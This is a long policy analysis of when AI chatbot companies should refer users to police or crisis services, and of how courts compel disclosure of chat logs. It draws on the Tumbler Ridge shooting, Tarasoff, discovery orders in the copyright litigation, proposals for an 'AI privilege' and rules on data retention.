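A company gains little by contacting a crisis line without the user's knowledge. Counsellors help by listening and by making a plan with the person, and they can't do either if the person won't answer. Emergency services can at least go to the person. The guidance for 988 centres is to transfer a call to 911, even without consent, if the caller is at imminent risk and hasn't been able to make a safety plan. This can bring the police. Neil Olson, a former manager at a crisis centre, told Scaffidi and colleagues that such a transfer is always the last option.

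By that stage, a 988 counsellor has usually talked to the caller and tried to agree on a plan, although some callers hang up first. A chatbot company's reviewer has only read the user's messages. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, suggested to NPR that a trained person could join the chat and ask what is going on. The user would have to know that a human had joined, and some would leave at once. But the company would learn far more about the danger from talking to those who stayed than from rereading the transcript, and it might not need to call anyone else.

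## Deciding when to tell the police

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it may refer imminent threats to others to the police, but not cases of self-harm. In April 2026, it wrote more firmly that it notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk to others. The April outline neither repeats nor withdraws the self-harm rule, which probably still applies to adults. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT directs users to emergency help, but they have to make the call themselves. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account of an arrest in Florida, also describes OpenAI as reporting threats to others but not self-harm. Sam Altman announced an exception for teenagers in September 2025, saying that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents.

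Self-harm and harm to others can also overlap. The man arrested in Florida had written that he would shoot his former girlfriend and then himself. OpenAI could refer him to the police because of the threat to her, but under the August 2025 rule it would not have done so if he had planned only his own death.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user in British Columbia spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence. Software flagged the account, and reviewers considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might commit real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account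 without telling anyone outside the company.

The user opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found this account only after the authorities released her name. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, then five pupils and a member of staff at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured.

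On 26 February O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. She said that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold required. She said it had since made its criteria more flexible, so it could refer a user who hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would have referred the June account under the new criteria. She also promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and better detection of banned users who return. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman wrote to the town in April, saying he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities.

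O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun revising the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work started before the shooting. A company that loosens its criteria should review the cases it recently declined to refer, starting with those its staff disagreed about. If OpenAI did this before February, it didn't say so in its letter to the minister.

*Mother of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI* (Patriquin, 2026) describes the first lawsuit, filed in March in British Columbia's Supreme Court by the mother of a girl who was shot in the head and neck. In April, seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in California. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school filed complaints in the same court, and the province and the local school board did so later that month.

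The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the company's leaders overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that the September complaints also allege that the decision came from Chris Lehane, who runs public relations and policy, or from someone under him, and that Altman approved it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that political or public relations factors play any part in such cases.

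No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. A judge has ordered the release of the shooter's conversations, which should show how specific her messages were.

### Why "imminent" is the wrong test

OpenAI judged in June 2025 that no attack was imminent, and it was apparently right, since the attack came eight months later. The imminence test itself may be more at fault than how the staff applied it.

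Requiring imminent danger before telling the police makes sense when the user is the one at risk. If a suicidal user isn't about to act, there is time to try something gentler, such as a helpline or a trusted contact. When the user is threatening a school, the police are no less useful if the attack is further off, because they have longer to find out who the user is, whether there are guns in the house and whether anyone else is worried.

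A company should therefore use imminence to decide how quickly to report a threat and to whom. If a user says they are on their way to the school, the reviewer should call the emergency number. If a user has a credible plan but no date, the reviewer should report it to officers who specialise in assessing threats and can check records before anyone visits the user. In this case the records would have mattered, because OpenAI's reviewers had no way of knowing the shooter's history with the police. The Wall Street Journal reports that local police had been to the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it.

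British Columbia's complaint says that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible but far from certain. The police didn't know what she was writing to ChatGPT, but they already knew about her mental health and the guns, and the attack still happened.

Banning the account also left OpenAI knowing less about a user it considered dangerous enough to ban, and she carried on under another account that it hadn't connected to her. A ban may still be right, since the company shouldn't keep helping someone who may be planning an attack. But a company that bans a user for planning violence should decide at the same time whether to refer them to the police, and should record its reasons if it decides not to.

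### What Tarasoff required of a therapist

British Columbia's first claim is that OpenAI was negligent because it didn't warn the police. In *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a consultant's analysis of the complaint, Sharma (2026) explains that the province relies on California common law, starting with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. No court has yet applied *Tarasoff* to an AI company.

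In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her, so they let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

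People usually have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. In 1976 California's Supreme Court made an exception for therapists because of their special relationship with patients. If a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should conclude it by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, that could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

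OpenAI has no such relationship with its users. It doesn't examine them, agree on treatment or meet them every week, and reviewers of chats don't yet have professional standards for a court to apply. The court's ruling on the campus police helps the company even more. The officers had held Poddar and questioned him about the threat, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff, so knowing about the danger did not give them a duty to warn her.

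The number of users is a weaker defence. By the time OpenAI's leaders made their decision in June 2025, software had flagged this user, reviewers had read her messages and about a dozen employees had argued about her. Nobody could reasonably expect the company to know what more than a billion people intend, but a duty that began only when a trained reviewer found a credible danger would apply to only a tiny share of conversations.

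OpenAI's detection system could help or hurt its defense. OpenAI chose to look for violent users and tells the public that it does so. The plaintiffs argue that this was a promise and that OpenAI carried it out carelessly. To win on that claim, they may have to show that the police or the public relied on the promise. But if courts impose duties only on companies that look for threats, other companies have a reason to stop looking. If courts also hold companies liable for threats they should have found, companies will lower their thresholds for reporting and send the police almost anything, because nobody is likely to sue them for an unnecessary visit.

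California narrowed therapists' duty in 1985, and since then a therapist has generally been liable only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Someone who describes shootings without naming a place or a victim may not meet that condition. OpenAI's criteria no longer require a stated target, so in that respect they are broader than California's rule for therapists.

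Moving the cases to British Columbia would still leave the question of when to tell the police. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), Canada's Supreme Court allowed a psychiatrist to reveal a client's plan to kill sex workers in one district of Vancouver, despite legal privilege. The danger had to be clear, serious and imminent, but the court accepted that a threat could be urgent even if it concerned some time in the future. The ruling permits disclosure but doesn't create a general duty to disclose.

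It is also unclear whether duties to warn save lives. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study of state laws can't settle the question, but it gives more reason to take the possible loss of users' trust seriously.

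*Tarasoff* therefore gives little support to a general duty to discover dangerous users. It gives more support to a duty of reasonable care once a company's own reviewers believe that somebody is in danger, although the court's treatment of the campus police makes even that uncertain. It doesn't support the case for companies referring suicidal users, because in *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978) a California appeals court refused to extend the *Tarasoff* duty to a patient who was a danger only to herself.

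The person under threat may want a warning more than a police referral. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous and failed to warn anyone named in his chats. A company often can't tell which "Sarah" a user means or how to reach her. American law may also stop the company from telling her what the user wrote, because the emergency exception covers disclosure to government bodies. Police can find her and explain the danger in person, so there is good reason to involve them even when nobody should be arrested.

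### What happens when officers arrive

A referral to the police often leads to a home visit, and officers occasionally kill the person they were sent to protect. According to The Washington Post, about a fifth of the people American police have fatally shot since 2015 showed signs of mental illness. The newspaper also identified 178 people whom officers shot dead from 2019 to 2021 after someone had called the police to help them.

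In June 2020, a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, during a wellness check. A former boyfriend who lived elsewhere had received worrying messages and asked the police to check on her. The officer went to her flat in the middle of the night, and later said that she had come towards him with a knife. Much like a chatbot company, the former boyfriend had alarming text, couldn't go himself, and had no control over what the officer would do.

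Very few police visits end in a death. Officers much more often take someone to hospital against their will, which can also do harm. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) compares patients in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who happened to see doctors more or less inclined to hospitalise people involuntarily. The comparison estimates the effect of admission on patients whom some doctors would have admitted and others would not. For this group, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months, and nearly doubled the chance of a charge for violent crime. The finding doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, but a company that works only from text will refer many borderline cases.

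A police visit is more dangerous for some users than for others. American police kill Black people at more than twice the per-capita rate for white people. A reviewer usually can't see a user's race and shouldn't guess it, so the company can't know how risky a particular visit will be. If the software also misreads some languages more often than others, the people it wrongly flags could also be those most at risk from a visit.

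Crisis lines seldom need to send help without the person's consent. According to the American government, fewer than 2% of contacts with the 988 crisis line result in emergency services being sent, and some of those people agree to it. A chatbot company might need to send help more often, because its reviewers don't talk to users as counsellors do. But NPR estimates that 1.35 million ChatGPT users are suicidal in a given week, so even a 2% rate would mean 27,000 visits a week.

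This evidence supports keeping the police out of self-harm cases by default. OpenAI's original rule was right about that, except when a user has overdosed and stopped replying. The evidence is a much weaker argument against referring threats to others, since it mostly concerns people in a mental health crisis who were not planning to attack anyone. It still gives the company a reason to care about how the police respond, because they may send armed officers to a user who boasts about guns, whether or not the guns exist.

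### What came of the referrals

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026 and that they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo points out that the company doesn't say which countries received them, how many concerned named people or how many led to arrests. Governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for data in the first half of the year, so the company now seems to approach the police about emergencies far more often than they approach it.

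News reports give the outcomes of a few cases, of which the Florida case is the best documented. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up in March. He later threatened rape and murder, and wrote that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave the county sheriff's office two months of his chats, which by then included threats against her family.

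Officers visited the woman first. She told them she had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react, and that he had kept contacting her from new numbers after she tried to block him. She had saved screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and a written threat to kill, and received eight years' probation without a formal conviction.

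This was a good referral because the chats named a real person and described a plan, and the police checked them against evidence that OpenAI didn't have. But the chats were unreliable on an important point. The man had told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that his lawyer later said he owned no guns.

The other case is less clear. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he would kill his son, who was eight, and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic bracelet and banned from approaching his son. OpenAI cites the case as an example of its referrals working, but the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty. The referral may have saved the child's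 life, or the man may have been held for almost two months over things he would never have done.

The farmer's lawyer also complains that investigators received only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read the chats in the Florida case noticed the same gap. If ChatGPT had suggested a crime story and the user was playing along, the user's messages alone could look like a confession to the police. Leaving out the replies also hides anything the chatbot did to encourage the user, which benefits the company. A referral should include the replies around each threat and mark as unverified anything the company can't check, such as a claim to own guns.

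Anthropic also reports users to the police. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two voluntary reports within six weeks and notes that the company has published no threshold for either. One user had allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. The company would have been entitled to report that threat, as any victim would, but it should apply the same standard to threats against strangers.

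OpenAI has promised a public report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country or any measure of how often referrals were wrong. Police forces don't automatically tell a company what they found, so OpenAI should ask them about every referral. Otherwise its reviewers can't learn which users they misjudged.

### What a lower threshold adds

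After Tumbler Ridge, readers may reasonably ask why OpenAI doesn't simply report more people to the police. The following example, which uses invented figures, shows what the company would gain and lose by doing so.

Suppose a company's reviewers sort the users who seemed worrying over a year into three groups. Suppose also that the police prevent half of the attacks they hear about, and that one in 50 police visits to a harmless person ends with that person hurt or detained.

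| Whom the company refers | People referred | Would have attacked | Attacks prevented | Harmless people visited | Harmless people hurt or detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a credible and imminent plan | 200 | 20 | 10 | 180 | About 4 |
| Added: users with a credible plan but no date | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 990 | About 20 |
| Added: anyone fixated on violence | 10,000 | 5 | 2 or 3 | 9,995 | About 200 |

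Dropping the imminence requirement prevents five more attacks, but about 20 harmless people are hurt or detained, four for each attack prevented. Many people would accept that, especially if the attacks were on schools. Referring everyone who seems fixated on violence hurts or detains about 80 harmless people for each attack prevented. It would also send the police so many weak reports that they might be slower to reach the 200 urgent cases.

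The company has to look at each added group separately, because an overall average hides the change in accuracy. If it referred everyone with a credible plan, dated or not, it could truthfully report that one referral in 40 was right, even though the figure for the people it had added would be one in 100. The same problem of predictive value makes most unreviewed flags wrong, but a mistaken referral sends police to someone's home.

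The one-in-50 figure depends on how the police respond. If a specialist officer checks the records, phones the user's family or arranges for a mental health worker to come along, fewer visits will go wrong, and the company can reasonably refer people on weaker evidence. The direct contact that O'Leary promised in Canada could matter more than the wording of OpenAI's criteria, provided that the person who answers does more than send the nearest patrol car. The Florida and Brazilian reports both went through the FBI first, which is a slow route when a user has written that they plan to act tonight.

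### Whether the law should require reports

At present, a North American chatbot company that learns of a planned attack can usually decide for itself whether to report it. The bereaved families and the province say this discretion failed. Their case is strong, because the people in the school had no say in how OpenAI weighed their safety against a user's privacy, and the company thought the user dangerous enough to ban. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only people who make money from these safety systems examine them. He wants the law to require reports of violent threats.

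Civil-liberties and mental health groups have good reasons to resist a broad duty to report. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued Washington, DC, arguing that sending police to mental health emergencies discriminates against disabled people. The National Alliance on Mental Illness campaigns for a mental health response to a mental health crisis. A duty with a low threshold would undermine both efforts, because frightened companies would report despair, delusions and bad jokes along with real plans. Mistaken police visits would also get far less news coverage than a killing by someone a company had failed to report.

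OpenAI's position lies between these. It told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement causes people and their families. Those are the right considerations, but the public can't see how the company weighs them, and in June 2025 its staff disagreed about whether to tell the police.

Canadian officials have discussed a duty to report in general terms. In May 2026, Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* quoted Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, as saying that Tumbler Ridge raised the question of what organisations must disclose to the authorities and that Parliament might well take it up. When British Columbia sued, its attorney general said she had proposed changes to the Criminal Code to make humans accountable for what AI does. Neither specified who would have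 to report, what would trigger a report or which officers would receive it.

Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including a crime that hasn't happened yet. Suspicion is a much lower bar than a credible and imminent risk, and the article doesn't require a stated target. It is uncertain whether a private chat with a bot counts as hosting, but OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the Act, which suggests it accepts that the Act covers at least some of its services. The article generally doesn't cover suicide because it is limited to crimes.

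A legal duty to report can produce a very large number of reports. American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) found that the police were overwhelmed by these reports and struggled to tell which ones to investigate first. Abuse material is also easier to identify than an intention to kill, because a reviewer can usually tell what a picture shows.

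That law requires companies to report what they find but not to search for it. This matters in the United States because a company that searches private messages on the government's orders may count as the government's agent. Courts could then treat the search as unconstitutional and exclude the evidence, and the person the law was meant to stop might go free.

A workable duty to report planned violence would therefore apply once a trained human reviewer finds a credible plan to seriously hurt someone else. The company would then have to tell a specialist police unit within a fixed time, whether or not the attack seemed imminent. If a manager overruled the reviewer, the company would have to record who did so and why. The law should protect a company that decides in good faith not to report, since otherwise its lawyers will advise it to report every case.

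Such a duty would still let a company hire few reviewers or tell them to treat few threats as credible. Lawmakers could partly address this by requiring companies to publish how many cases reviewers examined, how many they recommended for referral and how many of those recommendations managers rejected. If the plaintiffs' account is right, the Tumbler Ridge case would have been counted among the rejected recommendations in 2025, months before the shooting.

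## Responding to courts and litigants

A flag that helps a reviewer decide how to respond to a user one night may still be in a database three years later, when a prosecutor or an ex-husband's lawyer asks for it. In contextual integrity terms, the transmission principle has changed from confidence to compulsion, and the new recipient often wants to use the record against the user. Since the company can't choose these recipients, it can only decide how much to keep before anyone asks, how hard to resist a request, and how much to hand over.

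### Search warrants

OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) requires a search warrant or an equivalent order before the company releases the content of chats, except in an emergency. A judge signs a warrant if the police show good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For other account data, OpenAI accepts a subpoena, a demand for records that usually needs no judge's approval.

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose from 13 in the second half of 2024 to 75 in the second half of 2025 and 146 in the first half of 2026. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of ten emergency requests.

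A flag probably counts as content, so police should need a warrant for it. But if a company files it with login times and billing details, a subpoena might be enough. Companies should therefore state in their policies that they treat flags, safety summaries and reviewers' notes as content.

Investigators usually name a suspect and ask for that person's data. In a reverse search, they describe some data and ask whose it is. Anti-Corruption Report's *Gen AI Chats Becoming Evidence* describes the first known federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify an unknown user from prompts, in the Maine case *U.S. v. Hoehner*. In Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), a former federal prosecutor predicts many more such warrants. The FBI has also used an ordinary warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

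The Maine warrant sought only one person. Pfefferkorn notes that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can probably list every account that used it, although OpenAI's policy requires demands to identify the account unambiguously. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, asks how far back the company can search and whether prosecutors will look for a judge willing to sign a broader warrant.

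Flags would make broad searches easier. After an anonymous threat to a school, the police could ask for every local account that software had flagged for violence. With the hypothetical figures given earlier for rare risks, the list for a county with 100,000 users would include about 1,000 people who weren't planning an attack and perhaps one who was.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar search in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which asks a company whose phones were near a place at a certain time, in this case a robbed credit union. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains that obtaining location history from a company is now a search under the Constitution. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, so it hasn't banned reverse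 warrants.

EFF's *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* stresses that the Court treated records generated by a person's apps as that person's "own". Chats seem to fit that description. A flag about the user's mental state fits less well because the company wrote it. But if flags lacked the same protection, police could obtain the company's interpretation of a chat more easily than the chat itself.

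Police often don't need to ask the company for a user's chats. Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, found 12 court cases in two years that cited chatbot logs. A defence lawyer told them that suspects often let officers look through their phones. A student in Missouri did so after someone damaged 17 cars, and officers found that he had asked ChatGPT whether anyone could know it was him. But a phone shows only what its owner can see, so police can get a reviewer's note only from the company, if the company kept it.

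### Subpoenas and discovery

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery and can subpoena outsiders, such as a chatbot company. A teenager known in court papers as R.K.C. sued several social media companies in 2023, blaming their apps for his mental health problems. The companies' lawyers then put his conversations with ChatGPT into the public record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark. R.K.C. was 15 when the case ended. His lawyer told Waldvogel and De Vynck that the logs did not affect how it was resolved.

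People who sue over psychological harm often have to disclose therapy records too. The defence is entitled to seek evidence of other causes of the harm, but providing it rarely requires publishing a teenager's chats. A judge can limit the lawyers to relevant passages and keep those out of the public file.

In civil cases, OpenAI (2026) accepts demands only through California courts and notifies the user before disclosing anything, where that is legally possible and appropriate. It may reject a broad request, or object if the litigant hasn't first tried to get the data from the user. Notice gives users a chance to object, but these rules protect flags less well than chats, because the user usually has no copy of a flag and the litigant therefore has a good reason to go straight to the company.

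Courts have generally read the Stored Communications Act as having no exception for civil subpoenas, so a provider that the Act covers can refuse to hand over the contents of users' communications. If the Act doesn't cover chatbots, their users don't have that protection.

A court may still cancel the subpoena for another reason. In June 2026, a New York judge blocked a demand for the ChatGPT prompts of a defendant who was representing himself in *Assini v Hayward* (Fischer, 2026). She reasoned that he had used ChatGPT to prepare his case, and that people can reasonably expect some confidentiality from such tools even though a company stores what they type. Her ruling protects preparation for a lawsuit, so it wouldn't directly help someone who had written to a chatbot about wanting to die.

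### Requests from a dead user's family

Relatives may find the chats on the dead person's devices, as Sophie Rottenberg's friend did, but they won't find the monitoring flags there, which may show whether the company knew about the danger. OpenAI's page on civil requests describes no separate process for families.

American state laws generally give executors the content of a dead person's messages only if that person had agreed. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that executors can give the consent the Stored Communications Act requires, but it didn't decide whether Yahoo had to hand over the emails. A family that is refused access may have to sue to find out whether it has grounds for a claim.

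The dead user may have wanted secrecy, particularly from those relatives. A company could respect that wish and still tell an executor whether it had flagged the user, when, and what it did next. It could also let users choose who may read their chats after they die, as Google does for its accounts.

### The Tumbler Ridge chats

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for Northern California, ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI and Sam Altman, the defendants in the lawsuits over the shooting, had asked her to keep the logs out of the public court file. American court files are normally open, so the defendants needed specific and compelling reasons. Corley found they hadn't given any. The Canadian Press reports that she called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already made many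 of the exchanges public.

OpenAI argued that the Stored Communications Act supported sealing, but Corley found the company hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She dismissed its reference to British Columbia's privacy law as vague. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI also cited the continuing police investigation, but the police hadn't asked for sealing and the province opposed it.

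Corley allowed only narrow redactions, all of which the plaintiffs had requested. The redacted material includes advice on making explosives and other weapons. She ordered the rest released on 8 December and gave the parties 14 days to meet about filing the weapons conversations under seal. She refused to redact what the plaintiffs called "potential minor sexual content", because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

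The result is hard to fault on these facts, since the logs may show OpenAI's own failures and the company was a poor choice to defend the user's privacy. But relying on the lack of objections would be risky in other cases. If the shooter had told ChatGPT a schoolfriend's secret, that friend probably wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

The ruling is narrow, and other judges don't have to follow it. Corley was deciding whether the public could see documents in a court file, not whether a company must give a living user's chats to a litigant. The user in this case was dead, her chats were central to the lawsuits, and many of them were already public.

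### Millions of uninvolved users

The shooter's chats mattered because of what she did, but the users whose chats are in dispute in the news publishers' copyright case have nothing to do with the lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI models. Other publishers joined, and the plaintiffs wanted to search ChatGPT's logs for copied journalism.

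In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The order covered temporary chats and the output of paying customers' own software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). OpenAI didn't tell users until 5 June, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Someone who wrote about suicide in a temporary chat in late May would have wrongly believed that the chat would soon be deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

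Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. The law firm Anderson Kill says the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024, leaves out temporary and deleted chats, and is subject to a strict confidentiality order. OpenAI offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers' work. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* quotes OpenAI's argument that users had "no opportunity to defend their information from disclosure". National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the district court upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected both the privacy objection and the narrower search, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

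In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million ChatGPT conversations. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, describe them as anonymous and say they had only recently come to light. The conversations date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026) quotes Wang's call for a protocol to remove identifying details from these conversations too.

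The dispute over the logs continued in July. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the publishers asked for penalties and accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* adds the publishers' claim that for two years OpenAI concealed that it had tools to search the logs for their content. If that is true, an early search might have spared most of these users. The lawsuit is still pending.

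If one conversation in 10,000 mentioned suicidal plans, the two sets together would contain about 10,800 such conversations. The publishers' lawyers are looking for news articles and have no reason to identify anyone, but a user could still be identifiable without a name, for example as the only vet on a small island. A company could use its own classifiers to remove crisis conversations from a sample before handing it over. Few of those conversations are likely to contain copied journalism, and a neutral expert could check that the company hadn't removed anything relevant.

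### An "AI privilege"

During the dispute over preserved logs, Altman called for an "AI privilege". A privilege is a rule that stops a court from forcing people to reveal certain confidences. American federal courts have recognised one for licensed psychotherapists since *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), because patients are less likely to speak openly if a court can demand what they said. Altman argues that people now take the same private concerns to AI and deserve the same protection.

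The evidence scholar Laura Abelson told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts are unlikely to create this privilege themselves. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use a financial executive's conversations with Claude about his defence, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2026) notes that another federal court reached the opposite conclusion on the same day. Both cases concerned legal preparation, so a privilege for people who confide in a chatbot about their mental state would probably need legislation.

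Such a law would have to cover flags and reviewers' notes as well as chats. Otherwise a prosecutor could get the label "possible violent intent" while the conversation that explained it stayed secret. The law would also need a limit on subject matter, since few people would want to protect the Missouri student's question about whether anyone could know it was him. Legislators could restrict it to conversations in which someone seeks help with their health or distress, and a judge could read disputed chats in private. The law would only stop courts from compelling disclosure. The company could still read the chats and refer users to the police, so users who heard the word "privileged" might expect more secrecy than they would get.

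The most serious objection to the privilege is that it could protect the company. If OpenAI could have claimed it over the Tumbler Ridge chats, the bereaved families might have had to sue without their main evidence. A therapist's privilege belongs to the patient, so a therapist can't use it to hide malpractice from that patient. The same rule would let a user, or a dead user's executor, release the chats. That rule wouldn't help the shooter's victims, because her estate would hold the privilege. The law would therefore need an exception for lawsuits about the provider's conduct.

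OpenAI's positions in court are also hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company denies having a therapist's duty to protect others because neither it nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that, in a separate case, the company argues that a user agreed to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties. Each argument may be legally sound, but privileges normally protect conversations that both sides treat as confidential. A narrow privilege that belongs to users would be worth having, and legislators should require providers to keep chats confidential in return.

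### Deciding what to keep

Until legislators act, a company's best protection against compelled disclosure is to hold less data. Google did this with location data. Pfefferkorn reports that geofence warrants grew to more than a quarter of the warrants Google received in the United States, and that Google eventually changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer comply with them. A chatbot company can't copy this completely, because a reviewer has to see a flag to act on it, but the company can delete each flag once it has served its purpose.

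Deletion also destroys evidence of the company's failures. Without records like the flags that Adam Raine's parents cite in their lawsuit, a family would struggle to show that the company had any warning. A company that may be sued also has an obvious interest in a short retention period, so each type of record needs its own rule:

| Record | Reasonable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag that a reviewer dismissed | Delete after a few months | Most are false, and a court might take the label at face value |
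| Case in which a reviewer found danger | Keep the flag, the messages behind it and the decision together for several years | The user or family may need to show what the company knew |
| Case in which a manager overruled a reviewer | Keep for the same period, and don't let the manager delete it | The company has the most to gain from losing it |
| Totals without names | Keep indefinitely | They can reveal a pattern of failures without exposing anyone |

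Reviewers sometimes dismiss a correct flag. If the company deletes dismissed flags after a few months, a family that learns of the chats a year after a death might find no record of the mistake. Keeping every dismissed flag for years would preserve that evidence, but also a far larger number of false labels that police and litigants could request. Keeping them for a few months is a compromise, and the company should stop deleting a user's flags as soon as it learns that the user has died or been seriously hurt.

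It should also delete each label no later than the conversation the label was based on. Otherwise, a litigant could obtain the label when the user no longer has the conversation to rebut it.

A deletion schedule doesn't guarantee that data will be deleted on time. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must stop deleting relevant records, and a court can order it to keep much more, as Wang did. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that lets the company keep data for as long as a legal obligation lasts. The delete button should carry the same warning, since few people will read the policy before they confide in a temporary chat.

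## What breaches and secondary uses have exposed

When a company keeps records in case of a lawsuit, a thief can copy them and a new owner can buy them. Most of the known cases involve therapy notes, questionnaires or chats. No public case seems to have exposed a chatbot company's own flags, although one bankrupt company recently proposed to sell its internal risk scores. The other cases are still a good guide to what could happen to flags, since they involve much the same information and people.

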